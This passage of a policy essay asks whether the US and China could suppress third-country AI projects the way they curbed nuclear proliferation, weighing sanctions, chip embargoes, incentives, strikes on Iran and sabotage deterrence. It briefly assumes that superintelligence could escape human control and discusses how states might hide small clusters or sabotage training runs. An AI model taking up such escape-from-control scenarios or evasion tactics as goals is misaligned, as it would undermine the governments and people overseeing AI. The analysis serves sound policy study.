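The MIRI agreement partly addresses this problem, because its limits apply to every member's territory, whoever owns the chips. A patron would have to hide the work from the other power's inspectors if its client were a member, or break the embargo to supply the client if it were not. An unexplained shipment of 30,000 chips would be good evidence against the patron, but it could easily blame a shipment of 290 on smugglers, since there would be real smuggling too.

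Suspicion could do nearly as much harm as cheating. Chinese officials who saw OpenAI, Oracle and G42 sharing a campus would find it hard to believe that the American companies didn't know what was happening there. American officials would have the same doubts about Chinese companies that used a data center in Malaysia. Each side would have to decide whether the other's client had acted alone, and the patron would have a strong reason to say that it had, even if it hadn't.

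Enforcement would also be more dangerous. When Israel and the United States bombed Iran, Russia and China protested but didn't fight for it. If China used the MIRI agreement's emergency power to bomb a data center in Abu Dhabi, it would be attacking a country that hosts an American air base, and perhaps killing American engineers. Everyone would know in advance that China would probably hold back, so the threat of force would be least credible against the clients that a great power was most likely to use.

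### Would a shared danger be enough?

Supporters of joint suppression can answer that the Cold War superpowers had worse relations than the United States and China have now, but still cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons. In 1963 Kennedy warned that 15 to 25 states might have a nuclear capability by the 1970s. Robichaud describes a "tacit partnership" between Washington and Moscow that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, while their clients were at war in Vietnam.

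Robichaud cites a secret American study that named eight countries likely to have nuclear weapons by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Half were American allies or close partners, which makes the list look more like the likely AI projects than Iran and North Korea do. Australia, Japan and West Germany, the three with formal American protection, never built a bomb. Neither did Sweden, but the other four did. The record with the three treaty allies is better than the one with Iran and North Korea, though they are a small sample and may not have wanted the bomb very badly.

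Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman give the fullest explanation in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015). They compare the superpowers to a cartel whose members agree to punish anyone who breaks the rules. They argue that nonproliferation can be widespread only if the superpowers collude to coerce some states, and that they can sustain this coercion only if most other states comply willingly. They find evidence of such collusion in the negotiation of the Nonproliferation Treaty and in data on how the superpowers responded when states failed to join or comply. By their account, the regime prevented substantial proliferation.

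Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime*, also thinks superpowers can limit proliferation with the right mix of threats and bribes. He starts from local rivalries, in which each of two neighbors would prefer that neither had the bomb but fears the other will get it. This approach would help with some AI projects. The Emirates and Saudi Arabia compete to be the Gulf's center for AI, and either might accept a limit more easily if the other had to accept it too. It would help less with a government that wants AI for its hospitals and factories, because it would want AI even if its neighbor had none.

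Neither theory requires the superpowers to fear for humanity. Coe and Vaynman trace the collusion to the trouble proliferation caused inside each alliance. France tested a bomb in 1960 and left NATO's military command six years later. China received Soviet nuclear help in the 1950s, fell out with Moscow and tested a bomb in 1964. A client with a bomb needed its patron less, so both superpowers had a selfish reason to stop other clients from getting one.

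AI gives the patron a weaker reason of this kind. A country that trains its models on American chips, in data centers that American companies help run, becomes more dependent on the United States. Washington sells chips to the Gulf partly to create that dependence. The exception would be a client whose models became good enough to design chips or weapons for it, but patrons may not worry about that until it has happened.

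*Rival Hierarchies and the Origins of Nuclear Technology Sharing* (Colgan and Miller, 2019) describes how both superpowers gave up nuclear secrecy in the 1950s and began sharing the technology with allies, including France and China. Only afterward did they work together on the IAEA and stricter rules. Fifteen years passed between Eisenhower's "Atoms for Peace" speech and the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in that time France and China became nuclear powers. The competition to supply the Gulf with AI looks a lot like the early years of nuclear sharing, before the superpowers cooperated on limits.

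If American and Chinese leaders came to believe, as MIRI does, that any superintelligence built with today's methods would probably escape control, they would see a client's project as a threat to their own countries, no matter who owned the model. They would also have no reason to send forbidden work abroad, because an accident in Abu Dhabi would kill people in Washington too. In that case, the 1968 comparison would understate how well the two powers might cooperate. But leaders who mainly feared losing a military or economic race would see a client's model as an asset, and they might sign the same agreement while intending to keep such a model.

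Cooperation can also weaken after it begins. Petrovics (2026), in *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation*, argues that the United States, China and Russia still share an interest in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, but finds that their rivalry is eroding the cooperation that has held the nonproliferation system together. In 2017, Russia and China voted for the toughest sanctions on North Korea. By 2024, nuclear weapons were no less dangerous, but Russia had started a war for which it needed North Korean shells.

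In the 1960s each superpower could test the other's sincerity by asking for a concession that involved the other's clients. The Soviet Union's main demand was that West Germany get no share in nuclear weapons. The United States had planned a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and mixed crews, including West Germans, but dropped the plan before the two sides agreed on a treaty. The equivalent today might be for Washington to let Chinese as well as American inspectors into the Abu Dhabi campus, and for Beijing to allow the same wherever Huawei's chips are sold.

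## Would pressure work in time, and what could be offered in return?

The Security Council first sanctioned Iran in December 2006, and Iran accepted temporary limits on its nuclear program 83 months later, in November 2013. That is about twice the 42 months between OpenAI's releases of GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. North Korea first tested an intercontinental missile in July 2017, just under 11 years after its first sanctions.

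The Council was also slow to start. It imposed the first sanctions 52 months after the Natanz plant was exposed. Governments spent that time investigating and negotiating.

These figures somewhat understate how quickly sanctions can work, because the early sanctions on Iran were narrow. The EU's oil embargo took full effect in July 2012, and the interim deal followed within 17 months. A coalition that began with its harshest measures might therefore need a year or two instead of seven. But European governments gave up Iranian oil only after years of failed diplomacy, and the deal also had to wait for Iranians to elect a new president.

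Even 17 months is a long time in AI. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, a forbidden training run becomes about five times smaller in 17 months. In 83 months, or 6.9 years, a run at the MIRI agreement's limit would shrink to:

10^24 ÷ 3^6.9 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP

A single H100 could do that in about two weeks. Nobody knows whether the trend will last seven years, though.

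Forecasts of when AI will automate AI research are also uncertain. Scher and colleagues cite independent experts whose median dates range from 2028 to 2033. If sanctions began in January 2027 and took as long as they did with Iran, they would produce an interim deal in December 2033, at the end of that range. If AI advances much more slowly than these experts expect, ordinary sanctions could have time to work, but governments would also have less reason to impose them.

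### Denial is faster than coercion

The United States is now testing a much harsher form of economic coercion on Iran, a naval blockade of its ports. The blockade began on 13 April 2026 and paused from 18 June to 13 July, while the two governments had a preliminary agreement. By December it had been in force for more than 200 days in total, according to *Трамп отказывается от сделки с Ираном, а Тегеран готовится прорвать блокаду США* in the Russian magazine Эксперт.

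The American military says that by 11 November it had stopped Iran from exporting more than $30 billion of crude oil. But on 4 December Iran's top security official said the country's conditions for ending the war were not negotiable, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. The blockade may still succeed. Alan Eyre, a former American diplomat who worked on the nuclear talks, thinks Iran can't hold out indefinitely, but he expects it to escalate before it runs out of money. By comparison, an AI project with 290 H100s could complete two training runs at the 10^24 FLOP limit in 200 days.

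Refusing to sell chips can work faster because nobody in the target government has to change their mind. Suppose a project has 20,000 H100s and wants to train a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the chips again run at 40 percent of their peak speed, it would need:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 3.96 × 10^14) ≈ 6.3 × 10^7 seconds

The project would need two years with the chips it has but only four months with another 100,000, so an embargo that stopped the order would delay it by about 20 months, starting immediately.

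The same embargo would come too late for a project that had already bought enough chips. If G42 in the Emirates took delivery of all 35,000 newer chips that the US government approved for it, it could finish the run in under six months without buying more. An embargo would do even less about the few hundred chips that many universities already have. Denying new chips is the economic measure most likely to work in time, but only against large projects that still need to buy most of their chips. Scher and colleagues warn that the longer governments wait, the more chips will spread and the more the supply chain will probably loosen, so an embargo would grow weaker while governments negotiated it.

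### Counting the programs that never started

A coalition wouldn't need seven years if the threat of sanctions kept most projects from starting. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions against nuclear weapons have mostly worked this way. Leaders who depend on US trade and protection, and expect to lose them if they start a weapons program, don't start one. Those who start one anyway have less to lose or want the bomb very badly, so the sanctions that follow usually fail.

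Suppose 20 governments want a bomb and 16 of them drop the idea because they fear sanctions. The United States sanctions the other four, and one gives up. Someone who counted only the imposed sanctions would report a success rate of 25 percent, although the policy had stopped 17 of the 20.

Nicholas Miller, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested the argument on a worldwide sample of countries from 1950 to 2000. The threat of American sanctions became much more believable in the late 1970s because Congress had passed laws requiring penalties for countries that took certain steps toward a bomb. Miller found that countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start nuclear weapons programs after that, as one would expect if fear of sanctions mattered. In his later work, he measures dependence by trade, aid and the presence of American troops. For the 2014 article,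 he also compiled a data set of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese programs in detail.

Nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programs between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have since, according to Nicholas Miller of Brown University. In his 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, Miller found that sanctions on programs already under way succeeded in only three of 22 cases, or 14 percent.

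*Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019), a set of reviews of the book, describes other changes at about the same time. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, and the main exporters began coordinating their nuclear sales a few years later. Miller's result holds when he accounts for which countries had joined the treaty. But Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, points out that the treaty may also have influenced governments simply by existing, for instance by making sanctions easier to justify. These causes are hard to separate with so few nuclear programs to study. The reviewers still find Miller's main claim about sanctions persuasive, and that claim is a good reason not to judge the whole policy by Iran and North Korea.

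Miller's theory gives some reason to expect that joint suppression would work against the likely targets. South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates depend on the United States for trade, arms or protection, as South Korea and Taiwan did when they gave up their nuclear programs. Most of them also trade heavily with China. When Iran couldn't sell to Europe, it could sell to China, but a country under pressure from both the United States and China would have no comparable alternative.

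The theory looks less encouraging at first for AI projects that have already begun, since Miller finds that sanctions have rarely stopped a nuclear program once it was under way. But governments sometimes back down in two main cases, when they started before they had reason to expect sanctions and when the sanctions hurt more than they expected. South Korea and Taiwan are examples of the first, and Miller thinks the unexpectedly broad sanctions on Iran, which other countries joined, help explain why it made a deal. Miller likewise concludes in his doctoral thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, that a believable threat can stop an ongoing program when the country depends on the United States and underestimated the chance of sanctions.

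Mistral and G42 began their work when training a large model was legal and Washington was willing to sell them the chips. That makes them more like Taiwan in the early 1970s than like North Korea, so a sudden threat from both powers might change their plans. Anyone who started after a ban came into force would be harder to dissuade.

But a government that hears the threat also has to believe it. Congress made the nuclear threat more believable by requiring penalties, while chip policy has depended largely on licenses that officials can grant or refuse. The penalty also has to outweigh the gain from going ahead, which is less likely with AI than with a bomb. And as Fuhrmann's comparison with traffic laws suggests, a fine doesn't deter a driver who doesn't expect to get caught. A government that could hide its 290 chips might reasonably expect to avoid detection.

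### What an abstainer would get

The United States has always combined threats with incentives to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Besides sanctions, its tools include alliances, arms transfers, troop deployments and civilian nuclear cooperation (Bell et al., 2023). A country that gave up nuclear weapons could get help with reactors, and close allies also got a promise that the United States would defend them. Iran got less in its 2015 deal, mainly relief from sanctions that foreign governments had imposed.

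Reactors were an attractive offer because most governments wanted electricity more than a bomb. A country that agreed not to build AI would give up the chance to develop a general-purpose technology that it wants for its hospitals, factories and army. It could still use AI, since the MIRI agreement leaves existing models available and offers members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. But it would not control the price, the terms or whether the service continued. In return, it would presumably want access to the leading countries' best systems and some assurance that they wouldn't cut it off.

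In his review of Miller's book, Coe doubts that rewards are weaker than sanctions in principle. He thinks they should work if they are generous enough and the government expects to get them only if it gives up its nuclear program. In his view, France and Pakistan continued their nuclear programs because they expected American help either way. American companies already sell AI models in most of the world, and the US government promotes those sales. Access to these models is therefore a reward for abstaining only if Washington is willing to cut off customers who don't abstain, including some of its closest allies.

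Whether access would be a good enough reward also depends on whether the leaders keep training larger models. Under MIRI's halt they would stop too, so a state that abstained and had access wouldn't fall further behind. In the competition that Hendrycks and colleagues expect, the most useful systems would also be the most sensitive, and the leaders would be least willing to share them. Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that a state's economic power may come to depend on how many AI chips it has. A government that accepted this would want a large supply of chips as well as a subscription to someone else's model.

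Security guarantees are even harder to adapt. West Germany wanted protection from the Soviet Union, and the United States could offer it. A country that feared what American and Chinese AI might do to it would be asking those two governments to protect it from their own countries' AI.

### The promise to Iran

Under the 2015 deal, Iran had to cut back its nuclear program before it got the main sanctions relief. The American commitments were much easier to reverse, because President Obama hadn't submitted the deal to the Senate as a treaty and much of the relief depended on waivers that the president had to keep renewing.

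On 8 May 2018 President Trump announced that the United States was leaving the nuclear deal, although inspectors were still finding Iran in compliance. American sanctions returned in two stages that year. European governments wanted to keep the deal, but many of their companies left Iran for fear of losing access to the American market. The snapback clause protected the other parties against Iranian cheating but gave Iran no equivalent protection against an American withdrawal. Iran therefore responded mainly by breaking the deal's nuclear limits, starting in 2019.

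Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2019), written for the think tank CNAS, argues that such reversals weaken the threats his research supports, because deterrence works only if a government thinks it can avoid punishment by complying. Iraq dismantled its weapons programs after the 1991 Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003. Libya gave up its program in 2003 in return for sanctions relief and informal assurances about its security. In 2011 the United States backed the NATO air campaign that helped overthrow Libya's leader, Muammar Qaddafi.

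North Korea is a less clear example. It broke the spirit of its 1994 agreement by starting secret enrichment, but Miller writes that the United States had already repeatedly delayed promised benefits. Libya is ambiguous too. NATO intervened because of Qaddafi's attacks on his own people rather than his old nuclear program, but that distinction might not reassure a government deciding whether to disarm.

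Miller suggests giving Congress a larger role in future deals, perhaps including a chance to reject them, so that the next president would find it harder to abandon them. He also wants the benefits to arrive quickly, with export credits and guarantees to encourage companies to do business with the sanctioned country. Both ideas would help in a deal over AI. A law guaranteeing access to American models would be worth more than an official's promise, although Congress could repeal it.

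The leaders could also deliver the benefit in advance by giving an abstaining country the weights of a permitted model and enough monitored chips to run it. An order from Washington then couldn't shut the model down overnight. But the leaders would also have less control over the model, and the country might modify it, copy it or pass it on.

Abstaining also weakens a country's position in later disputes. Iran kept some centrifuges and its nuclear engineers, so it could expand enrichment when the United States left the deal. If a national AI company closed, its best engineers would probably take jobs in California or Beijing within months. The country would then have much less leverage if the leaders stopped sharing, and the leaders would have less reason to continue. China's participation might help if China kept supplying countries that Washington had cut off, but a country could hardly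 count on that if the two powers made all their decisions together.

### Bombing Iran

Israel and the United States turned to force when sanctions and diplomacy had not ended Iran's enrichment. Israel's attack in June 2025 forced the cancellation of a sixth round of US-Iranian talks. American aircraft then bombed three nuclear sites, and a ceasefire began on 24 June.

Officials immediately disagreed about how far the attacks had set back Iran's nuclear program. Trump said they had "completely and fully obliterated" it, while an American intelligence report found a setback of only a few months, according to AP's *Trump says US and Iranian officials will talk next week* (2025). Israel's nuclear agency claimed a setback of many years but gave no evidence. The speaker of Iran's parliament said the program would now move forward "at a faster pace."

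The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, once more during negotiations. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and fired on the Gulf states, which say more than 7,000 Iranian missiles and drones have hit them during the war. By December the heavy bombing had stopped, but the American blockade and attacks on ships continued. CBS News' *Iran vows to break stalemate in 9-month war* quoted Trump as saying on 1 December, "We don't think we need an agreement any longer." Three days later he said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes once it had a new government.

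Iran won't return to nuclear talks until the United States has met its other conditions, according to The Business Times' *Iran says contacts over ending war continue* (2026). It also refuses to let inspectors back while the war lasts. Two Western officials told Reuters that much of the missing highly enriched uranium is probably deep inside Pickaxe Mountain, a fortified site near Natanz. A European official said the campaign had "achieved the opposite of what was intended," according to Khaleej Times' *Washington, Tehran gamble on time as Iran war stalemate deepens* (2026). These officials spoke anonymously, and their governments have their own reasons to want the war to end.

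The campaign wrecked known enrichment plants, and no government has shown that Iran has since built a bomb. However, *Better Than Nothing Deals*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, concludes that air strikes can delay a nuclear program but cannot eliminate one as large as Iran's.

### Stop or hurry?

In March 2026 Kim Jong Un told parliament that the Iran war proved North Korea had been right to keep its nuclear weapons, and he called the country's nuclear status "irreversible" (Ada Derana's *Kim Jong Un says Iran war justifies North Koreas decision* (2026)). RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, reports that the attacks on Iran during negotiations also sharply reduced North Korea's trust in Washington.

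Western observers often agree with Kim about the incentive to have nuclear weapons. Chatham House's *The Iran war risks triggering a new wave of nuclear proliferation* (2026) notes that Iraq and Libya were attacked after giving up their nuclear programs, while North Korea so far has not been. Dan Coats, Trump's director of national intelligence, described the lesson in 2017 as "If you don't have them, get them," according to New Statesman (2026). Kelly (2025), in *My latest for Foreign Policy un-paywalled*, says that Iran, Iraq and Libya would almost certainly have escaped Western attack if they had been nuclear powers.

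It is plausible but hard to prove that North Korea's bomb has kept the United States from attacking. North Korea could shell Seoul with artillery long before it had a bomb, so the United States already had a strong reason not to attack. South Korea and Taiwan stopped their nuclear weapons programs, kept American support and became rich. A government on good terms with Washington could reasonably learn from them that stopping is safe, while one on bad terms would learn from Libya that it isn't. Narang and Vaddi (2025) argue in *The North Korean Way of Proliferation* that American policy can still discourage countries from seeking a bomb. Most of the likely AI projects are in friendly countries, which makes South Korea and Taiwan more relevant examples, at least while the host countries remain friendly.

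Like a bomb project, an AI project would be safer from attack once it finished, but for a different reason. A bomb deters an attack because its owner can retaliate with it. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP probably wouldn't deter the United States or China, but once training ends, the developer can copy the weights to other countries. An attack on the data center would then destroy expensive chips but not the model. A project that expects an attack therefore has a reason to finish quickly and make copies, and perhaps to choose small sites that outsiders won't notice.

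If MIRI is right that superintelligence would kill everyone, rushing to build it would protect nobody, and a government that believed this would have its own reason to stop. The threat of force is meant for governments that don't believe it, which are also the most likely to respond by speeding up.

### Sabotage as a threat

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will make sabotage itself rare. They argue that a country racing for AI dominance puts everyone at risk if it loses control of its AI, and may be able to dominate its rivals if it keeps control. The rivals therefore have good reason to interfere before the project is complete. Hendrycks and colleagues think this would be relatively easy, with methods ranging from covert operations against a training run to physical attacks on a data center. They expect the risk of such interference to deter governments from racing.

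*Superintelligence Strategy* describes a standoff in which a state's bid for AI dominance would be met with sabotage by its rivals. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that great powers are already in roughly this position. To keep the standoff stable, it recommends that governments say in advance what they would do at each stage of a dispute, make data centers more transparent to one another and build them far from cities. The theory is mainly about great powers, but a third party that made a similar bid would presumably face the same threat. The MIRI agreement also allows disruption if export controls and sanctions fail.

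Force could do more lasting damage to a large AI project than it did to Iran's program. Iran can replace its own centrifuges, but if an attack destroyed a large cluster while an embargo stopped new sales, most countries might need many years to replace the chips. Large data centers are also much harder to hide or bury. A government that believed a project might soon cause human extinction might consider even a few months' delay worth great risk.

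The threat is much less convincing against small projects. A government can't sabotage a cluster it hasn't found, and its threats won't deter a developer who thinks the cluster is well hidden. Covert sabotage may also fail as a warning. Training runs fail for ordinary technical reasons, so the target may not realize it was attacked, and other countries may not hear about it. If the saboteur claims responsibility, the target will be under more pressure to retaliate.

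The attacker may also have to guess whether the project is dangerous enough to justify an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear program, and that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, had earlier proposed preventive war against the Soviet Union. Governments did neither, and the feared nuclear war didn't happen. Someone who thinks AI is more dangerous than nuclear weapons can reply that the world was lucky, but these examples should make leaders less confident that a rival's project leaves them no choice but to attack.

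Retaliation can fall on countries that had no part in the decision to attack. Iran answered American attacks by firing on the Gulf states, where American companies are building some of the largest data centers outside the United States. If a coalition attacked an AI project, the target might strike back at a chip factory or data center in a country that had not agreed to the attack.

The coalition would also have to exempt some projects in practice. France, Britain, India, Russia and Israel all have nuclear weapons, so neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to bomb data centers there. The coalition could use force mainly against countries without a nuclear deterrent. Countries that expected to be targets would have a new reason to want one, so a policy meant to stop the spread of dangerous AI could encourage nuclear proliferation.
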